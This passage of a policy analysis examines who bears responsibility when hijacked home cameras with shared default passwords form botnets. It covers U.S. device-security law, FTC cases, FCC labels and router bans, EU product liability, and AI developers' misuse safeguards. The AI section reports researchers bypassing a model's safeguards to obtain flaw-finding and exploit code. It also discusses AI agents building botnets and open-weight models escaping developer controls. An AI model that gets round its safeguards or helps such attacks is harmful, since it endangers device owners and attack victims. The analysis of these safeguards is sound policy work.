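The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), in force since January 2020, requires manufacturers to give connected devices reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the home network, it meets this requirement when each unit has its own preprogrammed password or when the owner has to create a new login before first use.

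This is looser than the UK rule. The law describes two ways to comply and does not ban shared passwords outright, although it's hard to see how a maker could defend "admin123" as reasonable. The password clause also doesn't require unique passwords to be hard to guess, so whether a maker could number its passwords in order would depend on the vaguer requirement that security suit the device. A company that only puts its brand on finished cameras it buys doesn't count as the manufacturer, though it would in the UK.

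Victims can't sue under California's connected device security law. The state's Attorney General and local government lawyers enforce it, and it doesn't specify any penalties, as Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *California Passes New Connected Device Cybersecurity Law* notes. California's general unfair competition law may supply them. Since 2023, a device maker can also comply by earning a security label that meets federal criteria. Oregon has a similar law for household devices, according to Morrison Foerster's *New California IoT Law Requires Security for Connected Devices*.

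Like the UK rules, California's law may improve cameras sold elsewhere, but a seller abroad who ships directly to buyers may not know it exists.

### The FTC's cases against TRENDnet, ASUS and D-Link

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. Deception requires a misleading claim or an important omission, but unfairness can apply even to a maker that promised nothing, which matters for cheap cameras sold with hardly any description.

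The FTC brought its first case over a connected device in 2013 against TRENDnet, which sold cameras for home security and baby monitoring. A software fault let anyone who had a camera's internet address watch its video without a password. After a hacker exposed the fault in January 2012, people posted links to live video from nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs. The FTC alleged that TRENDnet had acted unfairly and had deceived customers by calling the cameras secure. The settlement required TRENDnet to tell customers about the fault, give them two years of free support and have its security independently assessed every two years for 20 years.

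The 2016 case against ASUS is closer to the example case because it involved a default password. According to the FTC's complaint, every router came with "admin" as both username and password. Other flaws exposed a feature that let owners reach a USB drive over the internet. In February 2014, hackers used easily available tools to get into more than 12,900 owners' drives. The router's update checker often showed the software as current when a newer version existed. ASUS settled on similar terms, including 20 years of independent audits.

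Because both companies settled, neither case led to a court ruling on whether poor device security is unfair in itself. The FTC's 2017 case against D-Link, another maker of routers and cameras, came closer to one. The FTC alleged that D-Link's camera software had a fixed login with "guest" as both username and password, and that D-Link had left a private key for signing its software on a public website for about six months. An attacker with that key could make malware look like official D-Link software.

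In September 2017 Judge James Donato dismissed the unfairness claim but let part of the deception case continue. The law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not have to wait until someone was hurt. But it had to allege facts showing that injury was likely, and its complaint did not identify a single customer whose camera had been hacked or whose data had been misused. Donato suggested that the FTC might have done better by arguing that people had paid for a device that was less secure than advertised. He allowed the FTC to revise the unfairness claim, but it pursued only the deception claims.

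D-Link settled in 2019 without admitting liability. It agreed to test products for flaws before release, provide automatic updates, accept reports from security researchers and undergo independent assessments for ten years. These requirements are sensible but apply only to D-Link.

The ruling is a single trial judge's decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. Still, it shows why this tool works poorly against botnets. The FTC sued only months after Mirai spread, but owners who don't notice a hijacking don't complain about it. The FTC could more easily identify victims when strangers publish people's home videos than when cameras quietly send junk traffic.

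None of the three companies had to pay a fine or compensate its customers. A company that breaks an FTC order can owe penalties for each violation, so a settlement does put pressure on it. But in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of recovering consumers' money directly in federal court.

### The Cyber Trust Mark

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, runs the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for consumer devices. The label could help buyers who can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) compares it to Energy Star, the U.S. label for energy-efficient appliances. A code on the label would lead to information such as how long the maker will provide security support.

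The White House announced the Cyber Trust Mark program in July 2023, and its rules took effect in August 2024. The FCC paused it in June 2025 over concerns about UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead it, which had testing sites in China and a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official under President Biden, objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China, Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports. UL withdrew in December 2025. Four months later, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, a U.S. non-profit that certifies connected devices, to replace it.

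In October 2026 the FCC asked for comments by December 23 on the label's design, on complaints and on checks after products go on sale. Makers would have to renew their certification every three years, and home cameras, baby monitors and children's products might face more frequent checks. The FCC commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027.

The security requirements for the FCC's Cyber Trust Mark aren't final, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*. The White House's 2023 description included "unique and strong default passwords", so a camera with a shared default password should fail if the final version keeps that requirement.

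The label leaves out some of the devices that botnets use. It covers only products with a radio, so a video recorder that connects by cable can't qualify. Products must also have a sensor or another part that interacts with the physical world, which seems to exclude an ordinary router.

Makers also have reason to stay out of the labelling programme. The FCC did not give participants a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if a labelled product is hacked, so a customer or regulator could later use a maker's public statement about its security against it. This is good for buyers who rely on the label, but it may put off cautious companies, and careless ones have no need to apply.

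Even a successful label would do more for owners than for third-party victims, because buyers may pay extra to keep strangers from watching their children but have less reason to do so to keep their camera from being used to attack someone else's shop.

### The ban on new foreign-made routers

The FCC's strongest action in 2026 restricted routers based on where they are made. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the U.S. The FCC refuses new authorisations for anything on its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a national security risk. On March 23, 2026, it added all consumer routers produced in a foreign country to the list (FCC, 2026).

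The FCC's ban on new foreign-made routers affected almost the whole consumer market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) notes that nearly all consumer routers are made outside the U.S. The rule covers routers made in allied countries as well as in China, and a router designed in California but assembled in Taiwan counts as foreign. Models that already had authorisation can stay on sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026).

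Makers can apply to the Department of War (the Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption lasting up to 18 months. Twenty-one companies, including Netgear, Amazon's eero and ASUS, had one by September 9. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) describes TP-Link, a large router brand founded in China, as a notable holdout.

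The rule initially allowed makers of affected routers to send security updates only until March 2027. In May the FCC extended the deadline to January 1, 2029, according to Daily Security Review's *FCC Extends Foreign Router Update Window to 2029 Amid Volt Typhoon* (2026). The rule was meant to protect Americans from hacked routers, but without the extension it could have left many routers permanently unpatched.

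States have used their consumer protection laws against the same industry. In February 2026 Texas sued TP-Link, alleging that the company had marketed its routers as secure even though Chinese state hackers had exploited flaws in them, and that it had misled buyers about its ties to China. TP-Link rejected the allegations. Like the FTC's deception cases, the suit depends on what the company told its customers.

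TV boxes have received less attention from the FCC. The September 2026 Covered List did not include them, although some arrive with malware already installed. KrebsOnSecurity's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2026) reports that Google and other companies dismantled a botnet of more than 1.3 million such boxes in November. An import ban might suit these products better than a password rule, because changing a password doesn't remove preinstalled malware. But sellers of infected boxes may not seek FCC authorisation anyway.

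### Does the country of origin matter for passwords?

The router rule would allow a router made in Texas with "admin" as the password on every unit, but a new router made in Germany with a unique password would need an exemption. Applicants for an exemption give the nationality of board members, the origin of every component and a plan to move production to the U.S. They also state who is responsible for software updates, but the form doesn't cover how long updates will last, whether units share a password or whether anyone has tested the router's security. ASUS could have completed the form truthfully while shipping routers with the "admin" login that led to its FTC case.

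The government's reasons for the ban include attacks on home routers, such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign that hid behind hijacked routers. But the U.S. Justice Department said in 2024 that most of those routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. Both companies are American, even if they make their routers abroad. A minimum support period like the EU's would have addressed the lack of updates more directly than the ban.

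The best argument for the ban is that a government could force a router maker in its country to build in secret access, and a unique password wouldn't protect against that. The departments can also ask applicants for more information, which could include questions about passwords, and production in the U.S. would give American courts and regulators a company they could take action against. But none of this replaces a security requirement, and the ban may even keep old routers in use longer if it makes new ones scarcer or more expensive.

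### The example case in the United States

If the 20,000 cameras had been sold in the U.S. in spring 2027, none of the three federal tools would probably have kept them off the market:

| Tool | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FTC enforcement | Little effect unless the maker feared a lawsuit | Order to improve security, probably with years of audits |
| Cyber Trust Mark | No effect, since the maker needn't apply | Loss of the label, if the cameras had one |
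| Import restrictions | No effect on most home cameras | Possible ban on new models |

The FTC would have a stronger case than it had against D-Link, since it could point to 20,000 hijacked cameras and a family that lost its videos. The owners' losses of €15 each could also count as substantial injury, because the FTC adds up small losses across many people. The maker might argue that owners could have changed the password, but the FTC could reply well by citing the difficulty that van Harten and colleagues' participants had. If the maker had also advertised the cameras as secure, the FTC could add a deception claim. If the maker were abroad, getting it to obey the order might be harder than winning the case.

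The label would have helped only if the maker had applied for it, failed and then fixed the password. A maker that saves money on passwords would more likely skip the application and sell the cameras without a label.

The Covered List mentions home cameras only indirectly. It names the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua and covers their video equipment for uses such as guarding government buildings. If either company had made the cameras, the FCC might have refused to authorise them because of their maker, regardless of the password. Any other brand could get authorisation. If the FCC had banned all new foreign-made cameras before it authorised this model, the ban would probably have stopped the sale of these cameras and of well-secured foreign ones.

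California's law is the only one of these measures that specifically addresses passwords. If some of the cameras were sold there, the state could sue the manufacturer, and the threat of a lawsuit might have led the company to use unique passwords everywhere. Like the federal tools, though, the law gives the online shop no way to recover its €1 million, so the shop would have to sue privately on other legal grounds.

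## What must AI developers do to prevent misuse?

Trying the factory login on your own camera is legal and sensible. Security testers do the same when a shop hires them to check its cameras, and criminals do it to strangers' cameras. Anyone can look up the login in the manual. When one of these people asks an AI model for help, the developer sees the request but usually can't tell who owns the camera.

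AI developers have written most of the rules against misuse themselves, in policies they can change whenever they like. The EU, California and New York also impose duties on the largest developers, but those laws mainly cover disasters far bigger than a botnet of hacked cameras.

### Which requests developers refuse

The large AI companies' usage policies forbid customers to attack other people's systems. Applying that rule to a single request is harder. Anthropic has published unusually detailed criteria for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, and the steps of a camera attack are spread over most of them:

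| Request | Category | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Change the settings on a home router | Benign | Help |
| Search the internet for exposed devices | Low-risk dual use | Often help, though it still blocks a large fraction |
| Guess the logins of devices | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Write malware or set up a server to control it | Prohibited | Block |
| Wipe data or flood a website | Prohibited | Block |

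"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders need the ability. Anthropic prohibits the tasks in the last two rows because they help attackers much more than defenders. Guessing logins is different because security testers do it as part of their job. Anthropic thinks the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorization. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block such requests until the company has better ways to check this.

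These categories make the camera owner's case less of a problem. A single login test is ambiguous, but the attacker in the example case also needs software that spreads, a server to control the cameras and a flood of traffic aimed at the shop, none of which an ordinary owner needs. A developer that looks at the whole job therefore has much better evidence than one that judges each request separately. A mistaken refusal also does little harm to the owner, who can type in the factory password themselves, though it does more harm to the paid tester.

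### Detection, bans and access for professionals

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several safeguards against misuse. The company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers in real time. The company also reviews past use for patterns of misuse, which can lead it to close an account. A ban that comes a day later may not help much against a botnet that spreads as fast as Mirai did.

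Developers also publish reports on the misuse they find. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned accounts that a Chinese state-backed group was using to break into companies and government agencies. Such reports help defenders, but they can't show how common AI-assisted botnets are, because they include only what a developer noticed and chose to publish. Security companies, not AI developers, published the most detailed evidence on TuxBot and the Gemini CLI botnet.

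For legitimate testers, the main development of 2026 is verified access, in which developers relax safeguards for people who prove their identity. OpenAI announced a pilot in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), alongside stricter baseline safeguards for everyone. In April it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less often when vetted users ask for help with defence. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who uses them. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in a limited preview in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

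Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users, after a review with the U.S. government |

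Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Most members must also let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, so a firm that wants to test whether a client's website would survive one apparently has to use other tools.

The programme suits large security teams better than small ones. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a published flaw. Without either, it needs a business registration at least a year old, evidence of recent work and at least two certified testers. A lone tester who checks cameras for local shops could easily fail to qualify. Working for clients requires separate approval. Anthropic may turn organisations away because it can't confirm what they do, or because the legal environment where they operate creates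 a risk that someone could force them to hand over access.

### How well do the safeguards work?

The best-documented test of a developer's safeguards began in June 2026, when Amazon researchers bypassed those on Anthropic's Fable 5. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. The U.S. government then put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify its customers' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

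The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, not to misuse overall. The new classifier behind this improvement also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A figure for how many legitimate users are turned away would be as useful for judging the safeguards as the 99%.

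Anthropic also gave other models the task from Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was arguing that Fable 5 had revealed nothing unusual. Still, if widely available models can do the same thing, blocking it in one model does little to stop a determined attacker. Guessing a device's factory login requires far less ability than finding these flaws or writing the exploit code.

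### Three laws for the largest developers

Three laws already in force or about to start set duties for developers of the most capable models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Strictest duties | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California |
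| Harm in question | Risks on a European scale, including large, sophisticated cyberattacks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

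The code names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with weapons such as biological ones, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Its description of cyber offence mostly covers large, sophisticated attacks on targets such as critical infrastructure, but also includes making attacks much easier for newcomers. The attacker in the example case is a newcomer with little skill, so the wording about newcomers fits the case better than anything else in the three laws.

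This case probably doesn't fit the duty well enough. The duty concerns what the model makes possible across society, and one botnet of 20,000 cameras would not prove that a developer had assessed that badly. The developer could also argue that AI seems to add little when the password is already known. If thousands of unskilled people began building botnets with the same agent, the Commission would have a much better case. It could fine the developer for failing to assess or reduce the risk without waiting for a victim to suffer a loss. The developer probably wouldn't have to report the two-day outage of an online shop either, because the Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property.

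### Fifty victims or a billion dollars

California's law applies even less to ordinary botnets. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

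All of this depends on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The losses in the example case are hundreds of times too small, and the shop's lost business may not count as property damage. Losses from many attacks can't be added together to reach the threshold, because the damage has to come from a single incident. If 100,000 DDoS attacks each cost their victims $10,000, the total would be $1 billion, but they would still count as 100,000 small incidents.

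Two other limits in the law matter for cameras. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so the developer could argue that the attacker was supervising the agent. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, an exemption that California State Assembly staff noted in their analysis of the bill. A password printed in a manual is a clear example of such information.

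Even the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would not have covered the example case, because its cyberattack provision required at least $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed somewhat from California's law but has moved closer to it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that the earlier version covered developers based on their spending on computing and set the harm threshold at 100 deaths instead of 50. New York still requires developers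 to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours compared with 15 days in California.

The RAISE Act also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own safety frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This gives a company's published promises some legal weight, but the frameworks deal with catastrophic risk, so a usage policy's rule against hijacking cameras would fall outside them.

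The narrow scope is partly deliberate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. In *California SB 53* (2025), the state legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might need further legislation later.

### Congress has not filled the gap

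The United States had no federal law of this kind by late September 2026. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 on intimate images posted without consent. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

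Senators discussed a stronger requirement, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Even this duty was aimed at catastrophic harm, so it might not have changed much for a shop that a botnet knocks offline.

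In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework yet proposed, but he thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state AI laws.

### What open-weight models change

Most of the safeguards above disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights. Someone who runs the model on their own machine has no account for the developer to close, and no classifier checks their requests. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but whoever runs it controls the software around it and can alter the model itself. For this reason, Guan and colleagues call companies' central controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm.

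A developer can't correct a mistake in copies of a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a camera maker that discovers its cameras share a password can at least send out an update or recall them. The developer therefore has to make its decisions before release. It can test what the model can do, keep some material out of its training, or give the model to a small group first.

The EU AI Act takes some account of this. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which would stop new official downloads but not the use of existing copies. The size thresholds are another weakness. A model that fits on a single chip, like the one in the Toronto experiment, was probably trained with too little computing power to reach the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, let alone California's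 threshold.

Some attackers who use open-weight models can still be controlled, though. Many people lack the hardware to run these models and use them through a hosting company, which can refuse requests or close accounts, as Nvidia could have done with the operator of ToxNetV2. A duty on hosting companies would cover this use, although none of the three laws was written mainly with them in mind.

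Open-weight models also benefit defenders. A one-person testing firm that can't get Red Team Access can download a model and run it on its own computer, without sending client data to anyone.

### Should developers have to do more?

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that the developer of a hosted agent sees more of an attack than a retailer or an internet provider does. A retailer never learns what happens to a camera after the sale, and an internet provider sees traffic but seldom knows who is behind it. The developer can watch the attacker build the botnet step by step and stop the work before the shop loses anything. It can also use one classifier to cover all its customers.

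Voluntary safeguards can also change within months. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 describes a loosened rule that lets the model look for flaws in source code. That may well be the right decision, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, but no regulator had to approve it. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53 may be too weak to provide that. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

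Security companies worry that restrictions on AI will hinder testers more than attackers. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI", Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. ArmorCode benefits from verified access, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the point holds for camera botnets. If an AI model refuses to help, an attacker can use Mirai's public code, rent a botnet or download an open-weight model, while a tester who obeys the rules may not do the test.

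As a rough illustration, suppose a developer blocks requests to guess logins, and four out of five blocked attackers find another tool that works just as well. If AI adds €100,000 to the damage expected from an attacker, as in the earlier calculation, blocking these requests prevents €20,000 of damage per attacker on average. If 10,000 legitimate users make the same request for every attacker, blocking it is worthwhile only if it costs each of them less than €2. For software that controls hijacked devices, there might be only ten legitimate users per attacker, which raises the limit to €2,000.

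The numbers are invented, but the ratio of attackers to legitimate users probably explains much of how Anthropic sorts requests. Verified access also improves the trade-off, because refusals no longer harm professionals who prove who they are. The share of attackers who switch to another tool matters just as much. If all hosted models refused and only one attacker in five found a substitute, the damage prevented would rise to €80,000 per attacker. This is a good argument for a common legal duty rather than separate company policies, but it weakens as open-weight models improve.

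Developers could also use their strongest models to help defenders. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, along with wider access to Mythos 5 for security teams. Such funding could protect cameras better than more model refusals would, if some of it went toward fixing the neglected software inside them.

Requiring AI developers to warn device makers about security weaknesses would have almost no effect on legitimate users. A developer that catches an agent logging in to thousands of cameras with the same factory password may know about the weakness before the camera maker does. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the maker, and the maker's 24-hour reporting deadline under the Cyber Resilience Act starts only once the maker is aware.

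## Can victims claim compensation from device makers?

In the EU, the family in the example case can probably recover its €2,000 from the device maker under the new Product Liability Directive, but the online shop probably can't use the directive to recover any of its €1 million. The directive makes manufacturers liable for certain kinds of harm from defective products, even if nobody proves that they were careless. It covers software, cybersecurity weaknesses and lost data. British and American victims have to rely on older rules, which courts and legislators developed mainly for injuries and damaged property.

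### Which cameras and countries does the Directive cover?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected from December 9. A product is placed on the market when a business first supplies it in the EU, which can be months before a family buys it. If an importer delivered the cameras to shops in November 2026, the 1985 directive still applies to them, even if the shops sold them in spring 2027. That would probably end the family's product liability claim, because the 1985 directive doesn't mention data.

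Member states have until December 9 to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, and there was no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden's bill would take effect on January 1, 2027, more than three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

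A family in a country that misses the deadline can't normally enforce the Directive against a private company. Courts there have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the family might be able to sue the government for the delay, but few people would do that for €2,000. Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, although the rest of the UK doesn't.

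### When is an insecure camera defective?

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider cybersecurity requirements where they are relevant to safety. According to the preamble, a cybersecurity vulnerability can by itself make a product defective.

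A shared factory password should meet this test. If the camera breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that happened, the court presumes that the camera is defective. The EU's radio equipment rules protect personal data, which is probably close enough to cover wiped home videos, though the maker could argue that those rules are meant to keep strangers from seeing the videos, not to preserve them. The radio rules don't cover a camera that connects only by cable, so the family would have to rely on what the public can expect. A decade after the Mirai botnet spread through factory passwords, a maker would find it hard to argue that people should expect one like "admin123".

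Telling owners in the manual to change the password doesn't by itself protect the maker from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. One successful claim could also help other owners, since a court can treat a camera as defective if it is from the same production series as one already proven defective.

A maker can also be liable for failing to supply security updates. Makers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence fails if the defect is a missing security update and the product is still within the maker's control, which includes being able to supply updates. Suppose a camera has a unique password, but a flaw in its software becomes public in 2029. If the maker never fixes the flaw and an attacker uses it to wipe a family's videos, the maker can be liable even though nobody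 knew of the flaw when the camera was sold.

The Directive makes manufacturers liable for covered harm that results from a lack of updates, though it doesn't require them to provide updates. Claims are normally possible until ten years after the product went on the market. The Cyber Resilience Act's usual minimum support period is five years, so a maker might lawfully stop sending updates in year six and still face a claim in year eight. Because a product's expected lifespan also counts, a court could decide that the public can't expect an eight-year-old camera to be as safe as a new one. Nobody will know how courts balance these points until someone brings such a case.

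### Which losses count?

Any natural person harmed by a defective product can claim, whether or not they bought it. Companies can't claim for their own losses, although an insurer that has paid the family's bill may be able to take over its claim. The Directive covers only some kinds of damage:

| What happens after the hack | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked heater overheats and burns someone | Yes |
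| A doctor diagnoses an anxiety disorder in someone whom a stranger watched through a camera | Yes |
| The same stranger watches, but nobody becomes ill | No, a privacy violation alone isn't enough |
| Malware from the camera ruins a laptop used for work and at home | Yes |
| It ruins a laptop used only for work | No |
| The attacker deletes private files | Yes |
| The attacker deletes files used partly for work | No |
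| The camera stops working | No, the defective product itself is excluded |

The family's €2,000 claim fits the Directive well because the preamble mentions the cost of recovering deleted files. The Directive excludes damage to the defective camera itself, but it treats data as a separate kind of damage, so the exclusion shouldn't extend to the videos stored on the camera. The claim would fail if the family had a free backup, because then it would have lost no money. The maker could also avoid paying by restoring the files itself. When attackers wiped Western Digital's My Book Live storage drives in 2021, the company offered affected customers data recovery services.

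If a parent had also used the recordings for work, the family could lose its claim entirely. The stated aim of this rule is to prevent too many lawsuits, but it is harsh on people who work from home. If the videos can't be recovered, compensation for their sentimental value depends on national law. Germany's draft allowed compensation for non-material harm under its general civil-law principles (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*).

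The 20,000 owners are in a worse position. Each spent €15 on internet traffic and cleanup, which doesn't count as injury, property damage or lost data. An owner might argue that the malware corrupted data by changing the camera's software, but a court would probably reject this because the software is part of the defective camera. A consumer organisation could bring all the owners' claims together, but their losses still wouldn't be covered.

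The owners may have more success claiming against the shops that sold them the cameras. Under EU consumer sales law, a seller is normally responsible for two years if goods lack the quality and security that buyers can reasonably expect. An owner can ask for a repair or replacement, which may be worth more than €15. National law determines whether the seller also has to refund the internet costs.

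### How would the family prove its claim?

The family has to prove that the camera was defective, that they lost something, and that the defect caused the loss. They can use the manual and other owners' cameras to show that the cameras shared a password, and the recovery company's invoice to show the cost.

The causal link is harder to prove. A failing memory card can also destroy videos, and a restart may have removed the malware. Courts presume the link if the damage is typical of the defect. The maker could argue that botnet operators seldom delete recordings. The family could argue that deletion is a typical result of letting strangers control a camera, even if most botnet operators don't do it. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Directive doesn't settle whether a court should judge this by botnet operators' usual behavior or by the typical results of a stranger controlling a camera.

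If the family's case is plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as login records or complaints from other owners. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the camera was defective, but the family still has to establish that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. Evidence that someone hijacked thousands of identical cameras in the same week would help a lot. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" test, according to Reed Smith, so the same evidence might help the family more there.

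Cost could be the bigger obstacle, because one technical expert could charge more than the €2,000 at stake. If the defendant is in another EU country, the family can use the European Small Claims Procedure, which handles claims of up to €5,000 and doesn't require a lawyer. The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

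### Does the hacker's crime excuse the maker?

Under the Directive, the maker's liability to the victim stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The maker can try to recover the money from the attacker, but the family doesn't have to wait for that. A court can reduce the payment if the family's own negligence, such as ignoring an available update, contributed to the damage.

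In British and American law, people generally aren't liable for crimes that strangers commit, even if they could have made those crimes harder to commit. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire damaged neighbouring buildings. The UK's highest court held that the cinema's owner wasn't liable, partly because it hadn't known that vandals were starting fires there.

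One of the judges, Lord Goff, described a case that could be decided differently. Someone keeps fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, boys get in and play with them, and a neighbour's house burns down. The person storing the fireworks should have guarded against interference by children. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, has a similar rule. If someone's conduct is careless because of the chance of a crime, the crime doesn't excuse them.

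The main reason not to put a shared default password on an internet-connected camera is that strangers will use it, and device makers have known this since at least 2016. The maker would therefore have trouble blaming the hacker for the break-in itself. It has a better argument about what the hacker did next, such as wiping one family's videos, because that was a further, unusual choice.

### Does the maker owe anything to the shop?

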